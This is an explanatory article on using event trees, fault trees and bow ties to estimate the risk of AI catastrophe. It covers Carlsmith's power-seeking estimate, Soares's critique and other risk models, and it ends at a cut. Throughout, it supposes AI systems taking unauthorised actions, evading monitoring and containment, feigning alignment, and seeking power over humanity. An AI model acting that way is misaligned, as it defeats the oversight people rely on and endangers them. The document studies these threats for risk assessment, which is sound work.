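# Event trees and scenario analysis for forecasting AI catastrophe

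## What an event tree is and how it turns scenarios into numbers

Event tree analysis is a method for working out what could follow from a single event and how often each outcome is likely to occur. Engineers developed it for nuclear power. The UK Atomic Energy Authority applied the idea to a reactor design in 1968. The name came from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used event trees as an alternative to fault trees that had grown too large to manage. Designers of chemical plants, spacecraft and tunnels also use the method. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed it to study catastrophes that have not happened and for which they have few records to count.

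### The parts of a tree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) explains event trees with a parachute jump. The tree starts when someone jumps from an aeroplane. The main chute opens or fails. If it fails, the reserve chute opens or fails. The three complete paths are a landing under the main chute, a landing under the reserve, and a death.

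The jump is the initiating event, where the tree starts. Analysts usually give it as a frequency, such as 50 jumps a year. Each chute adds a branch point, a step that can go two or more ways. The landing or death at the end of a complete path is its end state, and each jump has only one. A scenario describes the whole sequence from a starting point to an outcome, with or without a probability. The path where the main chute opens has no branch for the reserve, because the reserve can't change the outcome. Leaving out such steps keeps a tree readable, since ten yes-or-no steps would otherwise produce 1,024 paths.

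Choosing the initiating event takes judgement. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) advised analysts to begin by writing down the plan, which is what happens if everything goes as intended. An initiating event is the point at which events depart from that plan. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, might be asked to tidy a company's files. The plan is that it edits those files and stops. An initiating event could be its first login to a machine that belongs to someone else. Training slides from Idaho National Laboratory also include enabling conditions in an accident scenario, which are hazards that people failed to recognise or controls they failed to put in place. For the agent, an enabling condition might be a password in a file it can read.

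Every branch has a conditional probability, the probability of that step given that all earlier steps on the path have happened. For the reserve chute, this is how often it fails on jumps where the main chute has already failed. The reserve may fail more often for a jumper spinning under a tangled canopy than for a tester opening it on a calm day, so the tester's failure rate is the wrong number for the branch.

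With those numbers in place, the calculation is a multiplication:

*frequency of a path = frequency of the initiating event × the conditional probability of each step along the path*

This rule holds even when the steps depend on one another, as long as each step's probability is conditional on what came before. The probabilities at each branch point add up to 1, so the frequencies of all the paths add up to the frequency of the initiating event. The analyst can use this to check quickly for mistakes.

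### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs AI agents, and 4 times a year one of them takes an unauthorised action on a system outside the company. Monitoring fails to detect the action with probability 0.2. Containment means stopping the agent before it gets further. If the action is undetected, only automatic limits such as expiring passwords can stop the agent, and containment fails with probability 0.3. If staff know about the action, containment fails with probability 0.02. An uncontained action reaches a critical service, such as a hospital network, with probability 0.1.

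| Detected? | Contained? | Reaches a critical service? | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| No | No | No | 4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.216 |
| No | Yes | No | 4 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.0064 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.0576 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 × 0.8 × 0.98 | 3.136 |

The six frequencies add up to 4, as they should. Two paths end at a critical service. Since no single action can follow both, the analyst adds their frequencies, 0.024 and 0.0064, to get 0.0304 a year, or about once in 33 years.

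A yearly frequency can be converted into the probability of at least one event over a given period. Over five years, the expected number of events is 5 × 0.0304 = 0.152, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.152), or about 14%. This conversion assumes that the rate is constant and that one event does not change the chance of the next. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. If the company doubled its number of agents every year and unauthorised actions rose in proportion, there would be 124 of these actions over the five years instead of 20, and the same tree would give about 61%. People who misuse AI also learn from their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a phishing attacker whose first 100 attempts fail uses them to design the next one, so a model that treats every attempt alike will understate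 the chance of an eventual breach.

The tree is often more useful for comparing safety measures than for estimating the total. If the company halves the rate of unauthorised actions, from 4 a year to 2, the total also halves, to 0.0152, because every path begins with such an action. If it instead halves the probability that detection fails, from 0.2 to 0.1, the undetected path to a critical service falls from 0.024 to 0.012. But the detected path rises from 0.0064 to 0.0072, because monitoring catches more actions and containment still sometimes fails. The new total is 0.0192, a cut of about 37%. Even with perfect detection, the total would be 0.008 a year.

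Some input errors don't change these percentages. If the true rate of unauthorised actions were 40 a year, the total would be ten times larger, but the two measures would still cut it by 50% and 37%. The benefit of detection, however, comes entirely from the difference between the two containment figures, 0.3 and 0.02. An analyst who replaced both with their weighted average, 0.076, would get the same total of 0.0304 but wrongly conclude that better detection achieves nothing.

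### Fault trees and bow ties

The 0.2 for missed detection in the example was an assumption. In nuclear practice, analysts often get such a figure from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The NRC's parachute example includes a fault tree for the reserve chute. Under "reserve chute fails" are a chute that does not deploy and a chute that tangles, and further down are a broken rip cord, a failed automatic activation device, a dead battery and a faulty alternator. A fault tree connects to an event tree at a top event. The NRC's *Top event* page explains that the systems that keep a plant safe appear as headings across the top of the event tree, and each heading can be the starting point of a fault tree.

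Fault trees join causes with logical gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company misses an agent's action if logging is off (probability 0.05), OR if an automatic monitor overlooks the entry (0.4) AND a human reviewer overlooks it too (0.4). The AND gate gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the logging failure gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16, or about 0.2, as the probability for the branch in the event tree. Engineers also use the fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the outcome. The two here are "logging off" alone and the pair of overlooked entries. Touzet and colleagues note that a team can use the cut sets to decide which weaknesses to measure and fix first.

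Kaplan describes event trees as outgoing and fault trees as incoming, and the direction affects what an analyst can miss. A team working forward from an agent's unauthorised login may find harms that nobody had in mind at the start, but it will learn nothing about accidents that begin some other way. Working backward from a hospital outage may reveal causes that have nothing to do with agents, but the team will miss any harm it did not name in advance. An event tree also keeps the order of the steps, which an ordinary fault tree does not.

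Kaplan mentions another way to find scenarios, which is to choose a state in the middle and draw trees into and out of it. Safety engineers call this diagram a bow tie. A fault tree on the left leads to a critical event in the centre, and an event tree on the right leads from that event to its consequences. The diagram also marks barriers, which prevent the event on the left and limit the damage on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow tie for AI around the event "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". Their causes include deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. Their preventive barriers are adversarial testing, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Their barriers for limiting the damage are internationally coordinated shutdown procedures, human oversight and incident response plans.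 If one team manages both sides, the diagram makes it easy to see when all the effort has gone into prevention.

### When safeguards fail together

The AND gate in the fault tree multiplied 0.4 by 0.4, which is valid only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss an entry the monitor missed than any other entry. Safeguards in real systems often share a weakness. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* defines a common cause failure as two or more similar components failing within the mission time for a similar reason. Its example is a pair of valves on redundant lines. They have a similar design and manufacture and the same workload and surroundings, so the chance that both fail is higher than their separate failure rates suggest.

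Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a shared weakness is present 5% of the time and disables all three. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so each must fail about 5.3% of the time when the weakness is absent. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%. This is about 50 times the chance without the shared weakness.

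Testing one safeguard at a time would not reveal the difference, because each would fail 10% of the time in both cases. Three monitors built on the same underlying model could each pass a separate test and still share a blind spot. To detect this, testers need to measure how often the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed.

An event tree can represent the problem correctly if the analyst has those conditional figures. With the shared weakness, the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. Once it has failed, the second fails about 53% of the time, because the first failure is a sign that the weakness is present. Once both have failed, the third fails about 95% of the time. Multiplying the three gives 5% again. An analyst can also give the weakness its own branch point, before the safeguards, so that readers can see it. Writing 10% on all three branches would be a mistake.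 Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies of this kind.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

An event tree delivers a list of scenarios with a frequency for each. To get from there to a statement of risk, most of the field relies on a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split the question "What is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), in which *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* a measure of the damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

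*R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}*

Each path through an event tree supplies one triplet of scenario, probability and consequence once the analyst assigns a measure of damage to the path's end state. Kaplan and Garrick call a list of scenarios and consequences without probabilities a hazard.

Many textbooks multiply probability by damage instead. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives that version alongside the triplets. If the damage is in euros, the product is an expected loss in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the product misleading. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, but few governments would treat them alike. For catastrophes, the main concern is the rare and very large event, and the average doesn't show how likely or how large that event is.

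Their alternative is a risk curve. The analyst orders the scenarios by damage and shows, for each level, how often something at least that bad happens. For the AI agents, an unauthorised action of any kind happens 4 times a year, an uncontained action 0.304 times, and an action that reaches a critical service 0.0304 times. Two companies could have the same expected loss but very different curves. If the curves cross, neither company is riskier at every level of damage.

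The curve also doesn't determine what to do. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, because people always choose between options with their own costs, benefits and risks. Halving the rate of unauthorised actions cuts the total by 50%, and halving detection failures cuts it by 37%. But if halving unauthorised actions means switching off most of the agents, a company may reasonably choose to halve detection failures instead.

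### How sure the numbers are

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of unauthorised actions a year, and anyone could in principle count it. A probability measures a state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale using a lottery basket with coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have in drawing number 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for a horse race or for a mission that will fly only once.

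The distinction matters for AI because many of the starting events that worry people don't repeat. Although a company's agents may misbehave several times a year, the decision to release a particular model happens only once. A tree that begins with that release has no yearly frequency to multiply, so its paths end in probabilities that nobody can check by counting.

Even when a frequency exists, the analyst may not know what it is. Kaplan and Garrick therefore put a probability distribution on the frequency itself. Suppose the company's analyst thinks it equally likely that unauthorised actions happen once a year or 7 times a year. The average is still 4, but the five-year chance that one reaches a critical service is about 4% at the lower frequency and 23% at the higher. A board that hears only "14%" does not learn how uncertain the estimate is. For trees with many uncertain branches, analysts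 use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every branch from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range.

A probability distribution on the branches can't account for a scenario that is missing from the tree. Critics of the 1975 reactor study had objected that a finite analysis can't list every possible accident, because the list is endless. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this, but one of their two replies was that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so the objection can't count against reactors alone. This reply is weaker than it looks, because people probably know less about how a new technology can fail than about how an old one can, so the new one may have more unlisted scenarios.

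The other reply was to add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its frequency too. There is always some evidence about this category, because any event that had already happened would have its own entry, so nothing in "other" has happened yet. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, to estimate the category's frequency from the number of years without such an event. The method works well when there are many years to count, and reactor analysts could pool the experience of many plants. Three years without such an event is little reassurance, because even if an unlisted kind of accident happened once a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. In a later paper on the website of IAPSAM, an association of safety analysts, Garrick still called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative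 risk analysis.

### How the method reached AI

In 2017, Barrett and Baum applied fault trees and event trees to a superintelligent AI escaping human control. Koessler and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed a wider range of risk assessment techniques in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). They assumed that some AI companies were already using some of these techniques. They wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed more than 100 candidates to ten.

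Event trees appear under scenario analysis, not as a separate entry among the ten, and are one way to combine a few driving forces into a set of possible futures. A company might ask whether a technical breakthrough arrives, then whether rivals publish their models, and examine the risks each combination creates. Used this way, a tree produces scenarios but no numbers. Koessler and Schuett doubted that event trees and fault trees alone could give deep insight into AI catastrophes, because both reduce complex technical, economic and political causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. They also repeated a warning that there is little evidence that the scenarios produced by scenario analysis come true.

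In a later survey, Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, set a higher standard for the method. They define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity. They insist on doing both together, because estimates are incomplete without scenarios, and scenarios need estimates before anyone can compare one danger with another. Their comparison of techniques includes an AI example for each, five of which appear here.

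| Technique | Where the analyst starts | AI example from Touzet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An unwanted outcome | AI-made disinformation destabilises an election |
| Event tree | One initiating event | A developer releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | One component and the ways it can fail | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the system learns to deceive |
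| Bow tie | A critical event in the middle | People lose effective control of a powerful agent |
| System-theoretic process analysis | The controls on a system and the unsafe commands they could give | An automatic filter approves a disguised request for a biological protocol while the human override is delayed |

Their event tree branches on whether criminals adapt the released model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The end states range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The branches have no probabilities, and estimating those is the harder part. Touzet and colleagues say that historical data on AI failures is lacking and that realistic tests of whole scenarios are not feasible. They also say that most published estimates only measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk model but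 is little evidence by itself of how often harm will follow. They recommend getting the missing numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge, along with methods such as Bayesian networks that can revise the estimates as evidence arrives.

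## Trees built from argument alone

Some of the best-known models of AI catastrophe are based on reasoning about what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, without accident records, test results or expert panels. Where they include probabilities, these are mostly the modellers' own judgements. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a few minutes, but checking whether a model has the right steps is much harder.

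### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one kind of accident. The accident starts with a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own software or hardware. In a process called takeoff, each version builds a more intelligent one until one is a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree's top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, which the superintelligence causes after gaining enough advantage to dominate the world.

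Under the top event, an AND gate joins two conditions: the system gains this decisive advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of the two depends on three more, and all six must hold:

- Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the system from gaining the advantage.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
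- Nothing deters the system from acting unsafely.

The lower layers break some of these down further. A seed AI could come from a novel design, a copy of a whole human brain or some other route, and any one of these is enough. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model, and all three steps must succeed. For unsafe goals, Barrett and Baum considered three approaches to making goals safe and five ways each could fail, either before or during takeoff, which gives 30 separate points of failure.

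They then attached interventions using an influence diagram, which shows how decisions and events affect later events. Boards that review risky research affect whether a seed AI is created, and could also require developers to use containment. Support for safety research affects the 30 goal failures. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, helps only if takeoff is slow, because even enhanced humans could not keep up with a fast one. Restrictions built into the system and other AI systems that hold it back both reduce the chance that a superintelligence escapes. Each intervention has a separate arrow to each event it affects. For example, a review board might stop a large dedicated project but have little influence over an AI that emerged from existing networks.

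Barrett and Baum's model treats every condition as either true or false. It assigns no probabilities because they thought that estimating them properly would need much more research. The paper was forthcoming in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.

Barrett and Baum's model has a problem that better probability estimates would not solve. They listed four kinds of protection that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else. They did not know whether one of these would be enough or whether developers would need all four, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose each protection fails half the time, independently of the others. If one is enough, the AI is unprotected only when all four fail, about 6% of the time. If developers need all four, the AI is unprotected when any of them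 fails, about 94% of the time.

It is also easy to confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the measures for holding a superintelligence fail. They then restate this as a system that takes off *and* escapes containment. If each safeguard independently fails half the time, the chance of failure is 75% with the OR gate and 25% with the AND gate.

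### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assigns probabilities to estimate how likely it is that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research and charities. His argument doesn't need a seed AI or a sudden takeoff.

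Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic planning). They understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do (strategic awareness). He argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so a misaligned system, one whose objectives differ from those its designers intended, could have a reason to take power from people.

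He gave each premise a conditional probability. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | All premises so far hold | The path stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't avoid it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
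| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. As an event tree, the argument has one path to catastrophe and six that stop earlier. Two-thirds of the probability falls on the paths that stop at premises 1 and 3. Carlsmith's figures also imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned systems cause over a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

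Carlsmith explained most of his figures. The 65% for premise 1 was his own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion. The 80% for premise 2 leaves room for a future in which collections of specialised systems do most of the work. For premise 3, he thought developers would struggle to control a system's objectives, because training selects for behaviour they can measure. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it meets, and he expected testing to reveal many problems. He expected smaller accidents to give some warning before premise 4 came true, and thought people might still regain control after a trillion dollars of damage. He had not thought much about premise 6.

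He described all of these numbers as unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to above 10%. Colleagues commented on drafts of the report, but he warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

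AI progress between the original estimates and 2026 bears mainly on premises 1 and 2. Companies now sell AI agents, which is evidence that agentic systems are feasible and that customers want them. But even certainty about both premises would raise the product only to 9.9%, so a higher estimate requires a larger figure for at least one later premise.

Fast progress may also affect premise 3. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope was that researchers would have up to 50 years to work on alignment, and they will have less time if APS systems arrive early. Progress in AI capabilities is much weaker evidence about premise 5, which depends partly on how governments and companies would respond to a huge accident, and almost no evidence about premise 6, which is partly a moral judgement.

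### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to arguments like Carlsmith's predates his report. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a way to make almost any event look unlikely. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each one a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number.

Yudkowsky's example was Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. The statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass. When Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined Trump facing the late stages as the candidate he was early in the race. Silver should have imagined a candidate who had already passed four stages and was therefore probably stronger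 than anyone had thought.

The objection is that people fail to condition later steps on earlier ones, overlook other routes to the same end (so not every step on their list has to happen), and tend to choose middling probabilities, which multiply to a small number if the list is long. All three usually make the final probability too low.

One election is weak evidence that forecasters make these mistakes often. Yudkowsky chose the example after seeing how the campaign was going, and events with a 25% probability happen a quarter of the time. The rule about conditioning is still correct. Psychology experiments on how well people judge combinations of events are better evidence than any single forecast.

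Carlsmith tried to guard against the objection by writing a version with three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to about 4.6%. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary steps.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He argued that people who want to appear reasonably uncertain will choose something near 50% for every step. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lay between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

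He then tried the six-premise version himself, choosing 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The product was 69%, lower than his 77%, although the question had hardly changed. Carlsmith's own answer did not fall when he used more steps, but this is weak evidence because he had tried to keep his versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises.

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's framing of survival. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so humanity survives if any one of them is false. Subtracting his estimate from 100% gives a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, but doesn't test the estimate. Soares suggested an argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the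 chance of meeting all three conditions is only 22.5%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argued that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of asking only how it could avoid one.

Carlsmith replied that survival may not require all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity survived 30% of the time when at least one condition was missing, the total probability of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

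His broader reply was that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Splitting that claim into steps is the right way to see how unlikely it is. In his view, the author should find the steps that a claim actually contains and make any cause that links several of them a separate premise. He doubted that routes outside his six premises made up more than half of the risk. But he accepted that premise 5 might need a higher probability, because AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to take over completely.

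Listing more routes to catastrophe can make the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten routes a 5% chance. The total chance of catastrophe is 50% if no two routes can happen together, about 40% if they are independent, and only 5% if all ten depend on the same rare condition and always occur together.

### Recalculating Carlsmith's estimate

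The effect of the objection on Carlsmith's estimate is easy to test by changing his figures.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each 10 percentage points lower | 1.8% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each 10 percentage points higher | 12% |
| Soares's figures for premises 3 and 5 only | 27% |
| Soares's figures for all six premises | 69% |

Few people could defend a 10-point difference on any one of these premises, yet lowering five of them by 10 points gives about 1 in 55, and raising the same five by 10 points gives about 1 in 8. The figure of 5.1% is therefore misleadingly precise, and Carlsmith had good reason to round it.

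If Carlsmith had judged every premise without assuming the earlier ones, correcting that mistake could raise his estimate a long way, but not above 40%. The chance that all six premises are true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 40%, and would equal it only if the premises were linked as closely as possible. To reach 69% or 77%, he would also have to change his mind about the premises themselves.

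Carlsmith and Soares disagree mostly about premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones that they would learn something useful. Soares expected researchers to have less time and the problem to be harder.

On premise 5, Soares thought that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, and that AI development might pass through that range too quickly for a warning to occur. He also expected society to waste any warning it did get. He predicted that even after Covid-19, governments would not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but countered with the reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would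 lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an accident might change minds, but thought it very unlikely that the deaths would stop at 50 million.

### Three models from 2026

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, started from survival. Their argument for catastrophe has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four survival stories:

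- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

From this, Cappelen and colleagues produced rough estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity, based on judgements about how plausible each story is. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the estimate is again a product of probabilities. If each story has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is about 6%. At 80% it is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%.

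Starting from survival therefore doesn't answer Soares, because someone who assigns 50% to every story will still get a low probability of catastrophe. The stories may also fail for the same reasons. Competition between countries, for example, could both prevent a ban and lead developers to cut back on monitoring. The structure is more useful for choosing policies, since someone counting on a ban needs different ones from someone counting on detection.

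A June 2026 preprint, posted without peer review, uses a bow tie model to estimate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The model has six threats, including power-seeking and deceptive alignment, each with two or three preventive barriers. The modellers took their input ranges from published expert estimates and other literature. A Monte Carlo simulation gave a 12.8% chance of losing control, with 90% of the runs between 11.3% and 14.4%.

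This narrow range makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The simulation draws each value separately, so high values tend to cancel low ones. It also treats barriers as independent, although the same alignment techniques protect against three of the six threats. When the modellers raised or lowered the starting probabilities of all six threats together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, about three times as wide a spread.

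The modellers also reported an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, and took this as a sign that emergency measures would limit most of the damage. But their formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the low score mostly reflects the chance that control is never lost and is not good evidence that the emergency measures would work. Dividing the score by 12.8% gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could happen together.

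*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an October preprint, describes two sequences of events but gives no probability of extinction. In the first, harm from AI spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. In the second, which requires no disaster along the way, people hand over important decisions to AI, gradually lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back.

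Carlsmith's tree excludes that second sequence, because his premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage first. Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is likely could accept all his figures and still expect a much higher total risk.

The separate sequences also make it harder to treat evidence of serious harm as evidence of extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence for each step. But their three outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) can overlap, so anyone turning the sequences into an event tree would first have to redefine the outcomes as mutually exclusive end states.

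### Locating disagreements

A tree built from argument is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5% and Soares's was 77%, but those figures alone didn't explain the gap. By comparing premises, they found that much of it came from different views on how hard alignment is and how society would respond to a warning, both of which people can study. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly matched its claims about misalignment and power-seeking to Carlsmith's premises.

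Public debate seems to suit this approach. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments made by prominent supporters and critics of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they differed mainly over causes, predictions and what intelligence and control mean, and only secondarily over morals. Disagreements about causes and predictions can become branch points in a tree, though identifying these disagreements does not settle them. In an earlier project, opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and still moved little closer to agreement.

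Argument alone also can't show that the numbers are right. Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69% both follow from the probabilities they gave their premises, but any other probabilities would yield a total just as validly. If humanity reaches 2070 safely, that will count in Carlsmith's favour, but it will not prove Soares wrong, because his figures also allowed a 31% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, have since given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Their records are a reason to take those probabilities seriously, but the records come from questions that resolved within a few years, and most of these premises will take much longer to resolve.

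## Experiments on how people judge the steps of a tree

Carlsmith and Soares could not settle by argument whether splitting a question into steps distorts the answer. Psychologists can test this by giving the same question to different groups in different forms. The test works even when nobody knows the right answer, because conflicting answers show that the form of the question changed people's judgement.

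### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how leaving branches out of a tree affects people's estimates. They showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

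The 93 students who saw the full tree blamed 39% of failures on the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% on other problems. Students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. They assigned most of the difference to the branches they could see, and gave the battery 43%, compared with 26% in the full tree. The table's figures are from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*.

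| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. When the same three branches were missing, they moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", and students moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, though these figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. The groups were small, but later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough.

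In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A missing branch can therefore lower the estimate for the top event as well as inflate the shares of the remaining causes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might not think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories added to it.

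This is a problem for the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed as an answer to incomplete lists. Participants in the car experiment had such a category and an explicit warning, and they still assigned it far too little probability. People estimating AI catastrophe will probably do worse because nobody has seen most of the ways one might happen, whereas a mechanic has seen ignition systems fail and can remember this when prompted.

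### Detailed scenarios

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more likely. Every future that includes both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations is also a future that includes the break in relations. Rating the more detailed scenario as more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

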